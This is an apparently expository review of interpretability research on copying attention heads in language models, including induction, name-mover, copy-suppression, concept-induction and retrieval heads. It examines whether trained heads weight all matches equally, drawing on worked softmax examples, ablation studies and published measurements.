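A high prefix-matching score doesn't show how much a model depends on a head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by adding copying exercises to ordinary training text. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string. At first they added one exercise for every two natural sequences on average, then gradually reduced this to none. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for every version of each model.

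The exercises reliably increased induction-head activity but barely changed scores on standard tests with a few examples in the prompt. The 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 23.9 with the exercises and 23.6 without them. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the next item, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This hurt learning from examples more than removing random heads did, and the relative loss was largest in the models trained only on natural text. They conclude that natural text concentrates useful computation in a few heads, while the exercises create many heads that can replace each other. Induction may still have been useful in the other models, despite their smaller relative loss, because the remaining heads may have taken over. The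 smaller loss does show that training can produce the attention pattern without making the model rely on particular heads.

They also trained models on exercises with the second string reversed. Heads that copy backwards hardly developed at any size, so showing a model a pattern isn't always enough to create a head for it.

### What keeps β finite

Training stops after a finite number of steps, and if β grows logarithmically, the last steps add very little to it. But that rate applies to plain gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. The updates then don't have to shrink with the gradient, so β could grow faster than the theorem predicts.

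Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at each step, can stop the growth completely. The pull is proportional to the size of the weights, while the push from the loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so the two eventually balance. Adding decay at a rate λ to the equation for f, with c = 1, gives a balance where

$$e^{-2f} = \lambda f.$$

This puts f at about 2.9 for λ = 0.001 and 6.0 for λ = 0.000001, so making decay a thousand times weaker only about doubles the final margin. In preliminary experiments, Merrill and colleagues found that the usual amounts of weight decay did not prevent norm growth, though large amounts did. Those runs may have ended before decay balanced the growth.

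Some models also normalise each query and key to a fixed length before comparing them, so scaling up the query and key matrices doesn't change the scores. If each vector has 64 components and length 8, a perfectly aligned pair scores 64/8 = 8 and a perpendicular pair scores 0. With this gap of 8, a head with four matches among 1,000 tokens still puts 7.7% of its weight on non-matching tokens. Many such models also learn a scale for the normalised vectors, which can widen the gap if it grows during training.

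Finally, hard attention may not give the lowest loss. Suppose that after A B A B A C A the true probabilities are 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A, the same as the smoothed counts from earlier. If the head's output is the prediction, the expected loss is lowest when the matches get 5/6 of the weight and the mismatches, all of which are As, get the rest, which happens at β = 1.9. Raising β to 5 cuts A's probability to 0.9% and increases the expected loss from 1.02 to 1.36 nats, so gradient descent would lower β. If another part of the network supplies the smoothing, the head can become sharper without this increase in loss.

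## Which other attention heads match and copy?

In a head that matches and copies, what counts as a match depends on the query-key circuit, and what the head reads at the matched position depends on the output-value circuit. An induction head matches positions whose previous token is the same as the current one, and it reads the tokens at those positions. Other heads use a different match, read something different, or both. If their match scores were strictly yes-or-no, they too would average equally over their matches in the hard limit.

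### Duplicate-token heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences that stop just before a name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

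At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this signal to the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and raise the logit of "Mary".

A duplicate-token head matches earlier copies of the current token. It doesn't need a previous-token head, because the tokens it compares are already at the two positions. Two of the three duplicate-token heads in this circuit are in the first layer.

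These heads seem to output the position of the earlier copy rather than the token itself, which the current position already holds. Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs, and those of some induction heads that do the same job in this circuit, with outputs from other sentences. Replacements that changed the position signal did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. Replacements that changed the names but kept their positions did less than 8% as much.

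With an exact yes-or-no match, the current token would also match itself. The second "John" would split its attention evenly between both Johns, and the final A in A B A B A C A would give a quarter of its weight to each of positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The output would blend those four positions, so such a head points clearly only when there are few copies.

One of the three heads roughly fits this prediction. In ordinary text it attends strongly to the current token, and it also attends to the earlier copy when the token is a repeated name. The other two attend strongly to the earlier copy, even in random sequences. But each token in those sequences had only one earlier copy, so the test can't show how the heads would divide their attention among several copies. Wang and colleagues also left out a check of whether the heads' weights test for equal tokens.

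### Name-mover heads

A name-mover head matches a name that earlier heads haven't excluded and copies that name. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through the output-value circuits of the three main name movers, the name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

In the hard limit, the name movers would put all their attention weight on "Mary", but on average they put 59% there. Their scores also seem to have more than two levels, because the name movers receive two signals about what to avoid. Normally, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.55. Reversing the signal about which name to avoid reduced this difference to 1.77, while reversing the signal about which position to avoid changed it to −0.99, giving the wrong name the higher logit.

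A strict rule against repeated names would fail if both names were repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day". The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John caused no such increase. The rule therefore explains the type of error, but a model that relied on it alone would have chosen between the two names at random.

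*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revises part of this account, reporting that the model is about 80% accurate on the task, possibly because the right name has to score higher than every other token, not just the other name. The roles of individual heads can also change. When Wang and colleagues removed the three main name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

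### Heads that suppress copying

Two heads in the same circuit attended to "Mary" and lowered its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and suggested that they help the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that one of them does this more generally. If earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

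This head matches tokens in the text against the model's own prediction, not against the current token. McDougall and colleagues tested this using the head's weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a query representing a prediction of a token gave that same token the highest score. For 84.7%, the token the head attended to was among the ten it suppressed most.

They then removed everything else the head does. Keeping only its attention to the 5% of tokens in the text that the model predicted most strongly preserved 95.2% of its effect on predictions. Keeping only the suppression of the attended tokens preserved 81.1%, and applying both restrictions preserved 76.9%.

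A yes-or-no test for "strongly predicted" therefore describes fairly well where the head attends, but it doesn't determine how the head divides its weight. Suppose that after A B A B A C A, earlier layers predict B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. If both count as predicted, the head attends equally to B, B and C, and suppresses B twice as much as C. If the score increases with the predicted probability, a large β puts all the weight on the two Bs, and the head doesn't suppress C. McDougall and colleagues could not say exactly when or how strongly the head acts.

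Copy suppression also explains 39% of the compensation in the name task. Without the name movers, earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so there is less to suppress. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

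Olsson and colleagues had reported anti-induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and suppress the token that followed it. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied also had the highest anti-induction score in GPT-2 small. It doesn't have to find the earlier copy itself, because induction heads predict the token that followed and the head then suppresses their prediction.

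Sabry and Belz use "anti-induction" differently, to mean copying a sequence backwards. The causal mask may explain why their models hardly learned it. In A B C, C B A, the token needed after the second B is the A that came before the first B. That A's position can't store the fact that B came next, because it can't attend to later tokens, so the usual circuit can't simply run in reverse. A head would have to attend to the first B instead and use the information stored there about the previous token.

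### Copying tokens and copying words

The heads described so far copy or suppress single tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each and found heads that copy whole words. They call these concept induction heads.

Feucht and colleagues tested heads on words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The model reads random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. At the last random token, an ordinary induction head should promote "w". They took each head's output at that position, inserted it into a run where the first half of the text was different, and measured how much it raised the probability of "ax" one step later. A head that raises this probability probably carries information about the whole word. When random tokens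 replaced the word, the largest effects on the second token were at least three times smaller.

A similar test, which measured the next random token, identified token copiers. These heads overlapped little with the concept copiers. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token copiers attended to "window" and concept copiers to "ane". The causal mask gives a reason for this, since only the last of the word's positions can contain information about the complete word.

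The separation isn't perfect. The third-strongest token copier in Llama-2-7B also attended to the ends of words, and some concept copiers gave up to 0.20 of their attention to the next token. (These figures weight attention by the length of the value vectors, so that positions with little to pass on count less.)

Removing the heads had different effects depending on the task. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and had them produce a second list with the same words, their translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B:

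| Task | Without token copiers | Without concept copiers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little affected |
| Copying English words | Little affected | Little affected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little affected | Much worse |

The model can still copy English words after either change because it has two ways to copy them. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing token copiers from Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results. The difference between the two groups was smaller with single-token words but still present, so word length doesn't fully explain it.

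Without its top 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat, changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression with the same purpose.

Another experiment suggests that concept copiers carry meaning in a form that several languages share. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language but kept the meaning.

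Token copiers attend to the next token, as hard matching predicts when there is only one match. For concept copiers, the prediction depends on whether every token in a word matches or only the end of the word does. Feucht and colleagues report that attention can spread over the word, since "window" and "p" may already be enough for the model to infer "windowpane". A score that rises as the word becomes clearer would explain this better than a yes-or-no score.

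### Can a match of meaning be a yes-or-no score?

A head can copy a word's meaning without matching by meaning. In the "waxwing" test, the random tokens before the word repeat exactly, so a head could find the word by an exact match and then copy its meaning. The translation experiment shows that languages share what the heads write, but it doesn't show that they share the keys the heads use to find what to copy.

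Matching by meaning could still be close to yes-or-no if earlier layers gave all the words for one concept the same key. Otherwise, words match to different degrees, and a larger β shifts weight toward exact matches. Suppose an exact match scores 1 and a related word scores 0.84, the cosine similarity between the two versions of "National" mentioned earlier. At β = 10.1, the related word gets about a fifth as much weight as the exact match, and at β = 17.0 it gets about a fifteenth.

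Weaker matches also lose more of their weight in long texts. Let a passage that shares a word with the question score 1, a passage that only fits its description score 0.5, and everything else 0. If β is 14 and only one of these passages is present, its weight is:

| Mismatches | Shared word | Description only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 32,000 | 97% | 3.3% |
| 128,000 | 90% | 0.8% |

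Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found a similar pattern in trained models. The models had to find an item in a long text containing three similar decoys. When the question used the item's own keyword, Mistral-7B answered correctly about 90% of the time from 32,000 tokens away, and Llama-3.1-70B did the same from 128,000 tokens away. When the question only described the item, models were right at least 90% of the time from 1,000 tokens away but at most 16% of the time at the longer distances. Leakage is a plausible explanation, though the position encoding could also contribute.

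Repeated words may not all match equally strongly. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7B. These heads attended most strongly to a repeated item when the second part of the phrase had the same wording both times.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that let a model find a fact in a long text. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in unrelated text and asked a question about it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that get the head's highest attention weight when the model generates the same token. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

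Removing around 50 retrieval heads cut every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while removing random heads lowered scores much less. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, a typical attention sink.

The retrieval score can't show whether a head averages over matches. It counts only the position with the most attention, so a head with 20% of its weight there can score as well as a head with 99%. The needle also occurs only once. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which treats retrieval heads as a target for optimisation, uses the same kind of score.

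An ordinary induction head could also pass this test. A head counts as a retrieval head if it attends to an earlier B just before the model writes B. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) nevertheless distinguishes induction heads, which respond to local repetition, from retrieval heads, which copy what a question requires. It adds that the two sets need not be identical.

The choice of test strongly affects which heads are selected. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead selected heads by how much attention the question's tokens gave to the relevant passages. Only 8 of their top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were also in the top 32 by the original score. Removing their 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while removing the original 32 had a much smaller effect.

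In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) then examined what such heads match. They selected 16 heads per model by how much attention went from the question to the answer. When a question token also occurred in the text, these heads in Llama-3.1-8B put 9.0% of its attention on the tokens right after its matches, compared with 0.4% in other heads. In a Mistral model, the figures were 3.8% and 0.2%. In both models, the selected heads resemble induction heads.

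In Qwen2.5-7B, the selected heads attended to the matching token itself, which received 7.0% of their attention, compared with 0.3% in other heads. Oskin found heads of both kinds in Mistral-7B. A head that attends to the matching token can read the token's position and what came before it, but the causal mask prevents it from reading what came after, so other heads may have to fetch an answer that follows the match.

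Both kinds of head affect performance. Removing the 16 heads lowered Llama's score on a set of long-text tasks from 82.5 to 54.4 and Qwen's from 71.5 to 44.1. Removing random heads from the same layers instead gave median scores of 79.3 for Llama and 64.2 for Qwen.

The selected heads attend to the positions that a token match predicts, but over 90% of their attention goes elsewhere, which is far from the hard limit. The test may account for some of this, because the model processes the question separately from the text and the heads compare queries and keys without position information.

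Token matching also explains some failures. In one task, a text assigns a value to a variable and then passes it along a chain of other variables. Searching for the value given in the question finds the first statement but not the later ones. When Ma and colleagues supplied all five statements, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8. But some matches go beyond shared words. On questions that shared no words with the relevant sentence, their method scored 34.8 at 8,000 tokens but only 5.5 at 128,000. A standard word search scored 9.0 at 8,000 tokens.

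### Text heads that read speech

Induction heads can also match across different types of input. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, studied systems that connect a speech encoder to a language model. Training changes only a small network between the two. This network turns each 100 milliseconds of speech into a vector that the language model can process like a token, and the language model then generates the transcript.

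The recording acts as the first copy of the text and the transcript as the second. After writing a word, an induction head can match it to the speech for that word and read the speech that follows. Fedorchenko and Alumäe took the ten heads in each model with the highest prefix-matching scores on random text and blocked their attention to the speech. The table gives the word error rates over three training runs:

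| Language model | Unchanged | Induction heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

The effect on Gemma is larger partly because ten heads are about 5% of its heads, compared with less than 2% in the other two models.

An exact match on one previous token would work poorly here. Suppose a word lasts 300 milliseconds and produces three identical vectors. The second and third vectors and the first vector of the next word would each follow one of these vectors, so an equal average would put two thirds of the weight on the word the model has just written. But within the speech, the induction heads' attention peaked on the next word for 64% to 76% of tokens, so their scores must also distinguish the end of a word from its middle,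 or use other information about position.

Fedorchenko and Alumäe also found pairs of heads that together attend to the word just written. The two heads share keys and values but write in roughly opposite directions, so the pair acts like a single head whose weights are the difference

$$w_i^{(1)} - \lambda\, w_i^{(2)},$$

where λ was between 0.73 and 0.94. In Llama, this raised the share of positive attention on the right word from 52–57% to 64–67%. The improvement was smaller in Gemma and slight in Ministral.

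Subtraction can remove leakage without a larger β. In A B A B A C A at β = 2, an induction head gives each match a weight of 0.282 and each mismatch 0.038. Subtracting 0.27 times a uniform average leaves a weight of about 0.244 on each match and about 0 on each mismatch.

The table lists the match and the value for each kind of head.

| Head | What counts as a match | What the head reads |
|---|---|---|
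| Induction | A position whose previous token is the current token | The token there |
| Duplicate-token | An earlier copy of the current token | Its position |
| Name-mover | A name that other heads haven't ruled out | The name |
| Copy-suppressing | A token that the model already predicts | The token, to lower its logit |
| Concept induction | The word that came next before | Its meaning, mostly from its last token |
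| Retrieval, in Llama and Mistral | A position just after a token from the question | The token there |
| Retrieval, in Qwen2.5 | A token from the question | Possibly its position or earlier context |
| Induction, on speech | Speech that follows the word just written | The next word |
| Noise-cancelling pair, on speech | Speech for the word just written | That word, with less leakage |

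## Do copying heads in trained language models weight all matches equally?

Copying heads in trained language models mostly don't weight all matches equally, as far as researchers have measured. An ideal induction head gives every match the same weight, gives nothing to other tokens, and ignores how far away a match is. In trained models, much of the attention goes to tokens that match nothing, longer matches get more weight than shorter ones, and position often affects the weight. But few experiments compare equally long matches within one text, so the evidence against equal weighting is largely indirect.

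### Why a high prefix-matching score leaves the question open

For texts with any number of matches, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, compute the prefix-matching score as

$$I = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j}\,t_{i,j}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{i,j}},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the weight that position i puts on position j, and $t_{i,j}$ is 1 if position j comes directly after an earlier copy of token i and 0 otherwise. The numerator adds up the weight on all the matches, so it doesn't matter how the head divides that weight.

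At the final A in A B A B A C A, a head scores 1 whether its weights on positions 2, 4 and 6 are 1/3 each or 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. But B receives 67% of the weight in the first case and 20% in the second.

The usual test text can't be used to test whether copying heads weight all matches equally. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, for example, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) repeated a string of random tokens once, so each token in the second copy has only one match.

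To measure how evenly a head weights m matches, one could rescale its weights on them to shares $q_1, \dots, q_m$ that add up to 1 and compute $1/\sum_i q_i^2$. This equals m if the shares are equal and 1 if a single match gets all the weight. The uneven head above would score 1.5 out of a possible 3. Researchers rarely report such a number for induction heads.

### Where the attention goes in Mistral-7B

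Oskin published a census of all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B in November 2026. Oskin ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels, and recorded where each head placed its attention weight at 102,400 positions.

Attention sinks received 59.8% of the weight. Oskin defined sinks as the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions of each passage, newlines, and any other token that received more than 5% of a passage's attention. The share was 84% in layer 2 but 35–39% in layers 0 and 13. The census used passages of a single length, so the share could differ in longer texts.

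Sinks, like the extra position in the theory, seem to keep a failed search from adding noise. In both layers Oskin tested, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the latest 64 tokens hurt the model's predictions more than switching the head off. Ji-An and colleagues describe a clear case in GPT-2 small, where one induction head attended mostly to the first token while the random string was new. Once the string repeated, the head moved most of its attention to the tokens after the matches.

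A sink doesn't change the relative weights of two matches, because the ratio of two softmax weights depends only on their own scores. It is therefore reasonable to leave out the sinks and look at how heads divide the remaining attention.

| Where the remaining attention went | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content tokens further back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens further back, such as commas and articles | 17.3% |
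| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and brackets | 5.8% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, but matched on the model's internal state | 1.7% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| The token before that occurrence | 1.0% |

The token that a classic induction head attends to gets 1.7% of this remainder, or about 0.7% of all attention. These figures are weak evidence against the ideal because they average over every head, including the many that do other things, and over positions where nothing matched. The category also covers only the last occurrence, so if a head divided its weight equally among three matches, it would include only a third of that weight.

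Individual heads come closer to the ideal. Oskin identified 13 "reader heads", which read from earlier occurrences of the current token and whose attention helps predict the model's output. One of them put 51% of its non-sink attention on tokens that followed a match, though some of the rest must come from positions without a match. The next highest figures were 31% and 16%, and several of the other heads attended mainly to the earlier copy itself.

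### Longer matches get more weight

The census also shows that heads attend to some matches more than others. Oskin measured the length of each match by counting how many tokens in a row agree, going back from the current token and from the token before the one the head might read. Oskin then compared the attention on each token the head might read with the head's average attention at the same distance, to remove any general preference for nearby or distant tokens.

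| Length of the match | All heads | Most specialised reader head |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.7 times the average | 21 times |
| Two tokens | 3.8 times | 176 times |
| Three or more tokens | 4.6 times | 147 times |

Most heads that attend strongly to matches give longer matches more weight. In 107 heads, a one-token match drew at least three times the usual attention, and in 101 of these, that ratio was at least 1.5 times as large for longer matches.

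So these heads do not average equally over all earlier copies of the current token. They could still be matching in the hard sense, but with a score that counts tokens instead of answering yes or no. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, which Oskin cites for this comparison, constructs a two-layer transformer with such a score. If $o_i$ is the number of the k tokens before position i that agree, place by place, with the last k tokens of the text, and all places count the same, the weight is

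$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta o_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta o_j}}.$$

The weight grows exponentially with the overlap because softmax exponentiates a count. Each additional matching token multiplies the weight by $e^{\beta}$. As β grows, if r positions tie for the largest overlap, each one's weight approaches 1/r, and the weights of all shorter matches approach 0.

In the text D A B A B D A C D A, the earlier As are again followed by B, B and C. The text ends in D A. The first B and the C also come after D A, so each has an overlap of 2. The second B comes after B A, so it has an overlap of 1.

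| β | First B | Second B | C | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 11% | 30% | 29% |
| 2 | 44% | 6% | 44% | 6% |
| 5 | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% | 0.02% |
| limit | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

An equal average over all three matches would favor B over C by two to one. If the score counts matching tokens, only the two longest matches keep any weight in the limit, so B and C tie.

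Mistral's heads fit this formula only roughly. Under exponential weighting, each additional matching token would multiply the weight by the same factor, but the pooled figures rise by a factor of 2.2 from one token to two and by only 1.2 after that. In the most specialised head, the figure rises by a factor of 8.5 and then falls slightly. The growth may level off because a two-token match already gets so much of the weight that little is left to gain, because several long matches share the weight, or because the heads compare only two tokens.

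The two studies also measure matches differently. Suppose a text ends in D A and an earlier token comes after D B. The construction gives that token an overlap of 1 because D is in the same position in both pairs. Oskin's measure gives it 0 because the last tokens of the two pairs, A and B, differ.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* also describes small transformers trained on sequences drawn from a vocabulary of five tokens, in which the next token depended on the last two. In one version of the task, contexts that shared their latest token tended to have similar successors. Models trained on this version gave more weight to a position that matched only the latest token than to one that matched only the older token. Two positions that each match one token can therefore get different weights, and the difference is useful in this task.

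The paper also derives an approximate β at which partial matches have, on average, the effect of adding α imaginary observations of each token:

$$e^{\beta} \approx 1 + \frac{V}{R-1}, \qquad R^k = 1 + \frac{\alpha V^{k+1}}{T-k-1},$$

where V is the number of possible tokens and T the length of the text. With V = 5, k = 2 and α = 1, this gives a β of about 2.0 for 64 tokens and 4.4 for 1,000. In the experiments, a β set in this way came close to the best possible predictions, while a very large β did much worse on short texts. A head that spreads its weight over matches of different lengths may simply be predicting well.

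### Choosing between occurrences of the same token

Match length doesn't explain all the unevenness in Mistral-7B. Oskin tested a rule that looks at which earlier occurrence of the current token a group of 16 reader heads attends to, and predicts whatever followed it. The test measured how much this rule increased a fixed word-based forecaster's agreement with Mistral's top prediction. Oskin chose the heads on one half of the novels, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The 13 heads chosen both times are the reader heads described above.

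| How the rule picks an earlier occurrence | Gain in agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Attention of the 16 reader heads | 1.56 and 1.60 |
| Four rules based on the text, including the longest match | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Attention of all 1,024 heads added together | 0.77 and 0.38 |
| The latest occurrence | 0.59 and 0.74 |
| A random occurrence | 0.30 and 0.49 |
| The occurrence with the most frequent successor | 0.16 and 0.62 |

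If the reader heads weighted all occurrences equally, picking the one with the most weight would be no better than picking at random. It gained three to five times as much as a random pick, so the differences in weight help predict the model's output. The last row is the closest to an equal average, which also favors the most frequent successor, and its gain was small. That comparison is less conclusive because the word-based forecaster may already account for frequent successors.

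The heads also did better than the longest-match rule, and the two picked the same occurrence only about half the time. In about 80% of the cases where the heads were right and the rule was wrong, Oskin found that the occurrence the heads picked shared no preceding token with the current text. In most of the cases, it also wasn't the latest occurrence. In one example, the model completed "to pay the" with "coach", which had followed "to tell the" earlier in the same scene. The heads may be picking occurrences based on the scene or the person under discussion. However, looking only at cases where the longest-match rule fails favors occurrences with little shared wording, and Oskin didn't measure how common those are overall.

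Oskin did not ablate the reader heads, so the census can't show that they cause the model's predictions. It shows where attention goes and how well attention predicts the output.

*France or Spain or Germany or France* (February 2026) examines a similar choice. Its main example starts with a sentence in which Mary will study philosophy in "France or Spain" or mathematics in "Germany or France". The next sentence begins "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or", and the model has to continue it. The paper follows nine induction heads in Llama-2-7B, which on average attended strongly to the second "France" in the first sentence. This attention disappeared when the first sentence was a plain list that also mentioned one country twice.

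The paper attributes this to each "France" carrying information about its own context. To test this, the researchers copied the model's internal vector from one of the two mentions into a later, ambiguous "France". This made the model more likely to continue with the subject that belonged to that mention. The result is good evidence that two copies of a word can have different representations, which would make exact ties between their attention scores unlikely.

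Context is a less certain explanation for the attention pattern, because a longer match would also produce it. The text ends in "Germany or", and only the second "France" follows those words. The heads' attention was also much weaker when the first sentence had "France or Germany" instead, which a longer match would explain. The plain list contains no "or", so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

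### How distance changes the weights

Distance can be included in the match score as a separate term. If a position's score is $c_i + p_i$, where $c_i$ depends on the content there and $p_i$ on the position, its weight is proportional to

$$e^{\beta c_i}\cdot e^{\beta p_i}.$$

Two exact matches have the same content factor, so the ratio of their weights is $e^{\beta(p_i-p_j)}$. They get equal weights only if their positional factors are equal. Suppose the positional factor doubles every four tokens towards the end of the text. In the running example, positions 2, 4 and 6 then get 23%, 32% and 45% of the weight on the matches, so B's share falls from 67% to 55% and C's rises from 33% to 45%. The weights separate exactly into content and positional factors under a distance penalty like ALiBi's, but only approximately under RoPE, where content and distance interact.

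One way to estimate the positional factor is to average a head's attention over many random texts, so that no position has better content than another. An undated blog post, *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, does this for a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. The induction head attended more to recent tokens in texts of 7 tokens and, less smoothly, in texts of 48.

The post also reports a test with two conflicting matches. In each text, an early A was followed by B, a later A by C, and the text ended with a third A. When the second A was at least five tokens from the end, the model gave B and C roughly equal probabilities, as an equal average would. When it was closer, C became clearly more likely and received more of the head's attention, while B's probability stayed about the same. This small head therefore weighted the matches fairly equally, except at short range.

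Removing the position embeddings and seven of the eight first-layer heads did not eliminate the recency effect. The post tentatively suggests that averaging causes the effect. When a first-layer head averages $n$ unrelated vectors, the length of the result shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so keys late in a text differ systematically from early ones. If this is right, matches can have slightly different scores even in a model with no explicit information about position.

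Scores also vary with distance from the match. Ji-An and colleagues took the scores that induction heads assign before softmax and averaged them by lag, which is a token's position relative to the earlier copy of the current token. An ideal head's scores would spike at a lag of +1 and be flat everywhere else. In GPT-2 small, tokens within two positions of the match scored higher on average than tokens four or more positions away, and tokens after the match scored higher than tokens before it. Mismatches therefore don't all have the same score. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so these neighbours may still get little weight.

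The scores may be higher after the match because a previous-token head is blurred and also picks up tokens from further back. A token two or three places after the match can then carry a trace of the matched token, but the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from doing so. Ji-An and colleagues compare the pattern with human memory, because people recalling a list tend to move to neighbouring items, more often forwards than backwards. They fitted the lag curves with a psychological model in which a slowly changing context links neighbouring items. For the 20 strongest induction heads across 12 language models, its average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters.

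Mistry and colleagues found both effects in GPT-2 models they trained on Wikipedia articles. The extra attention after the match faded with a time constant of about three tokens. To isolate recency, they ignored everything within 50 positions of the match and fitted a straight line to the rest. The line sloped towards recent tokens and became steeper until about training step 3,000 of 4,000. In models trained on larger collections of web text, distance affected attention in more complicated ways that a single slope didn't describe.

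Models can also favor the start of a text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes this to attention sinks. Applying dropout to whole layers with strong sinks removed the models' advantage on the first items of a list. But it also worsened recall across the rest of the list, and dropout disrupts everything else in a layer too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sinks.

### When one key has several values

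In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing equal averaging at the level of a whole model. They repeated one token several times in a random text, put a different token after it each time, and ended the text with the repeated token. If the model averaged equally over the matches, the tokens that followed it earlier should all be equally likely to come next. They averaged the results over about 5,000 texts per condition, so no particular token could favor a position.

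In all seven models, the successors stood out from the tokens around them, but some stood out more than others. Mistral-7B favored late successors. Gemma 2 favored successors in the middle when there were few repetitions and at the end when there were many. Falcon-Mamba favored early successors even though it has no attention heads, so a position bias in a model's output doesn't have to come from attention.

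In the four transformers, Bajaj and colleagues removed between 1 and 100 induction heads. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this lowered the successors' average probability more than removing random heads did. The largest difference was only about 0.02 percentage points, and the probabilities themselves were very small.

They also placed a distinct token before each of five copies of the repeated token and ended the text with one of these pairs, so that one successor had a two-token match and the other four had a one-token match. The transformers mostly gave the highest probability to the successor with the two-token match, with smaller peaks at the other four. A head that counts matching tokens would behave like this at a moderate β. Removing induction heads often made the five probabilities more equal.

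Models can make mistakes when the context gives conflicting values for a key and they have to report the current one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as a new value for "visual art", and then asked for the last value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same key. Telling the models to ignore earlier values helped only a little. Accuracy also fell when the researchers held input length constant, so longer inputs alone can't explain the decline.

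Competition between matches could produce a curve like this. With equal weighting, the latest of N values gets 1/N of the weight. If instead the latest value has an advantage of b in its score, after multiplication by β, its share is

$$\frac{e^b}{e^b+N-1}.$$

With $e^b = 50$, the formula gives 96% for three values, 51% for 50 and 14% for 300. Plotted against ln N, it is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle. Wang and Sun didn't measure attention, so this is only a possible explanation.

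In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), Chattaraj and Raj asked 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 models, for either the first or the latest value of a key. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values and fell to 25% with 300. Every model scored higher overall on first values, though the two scores were almost the same for Claude Opus 4.5. An equal average over the values would not favor the first over the latest.

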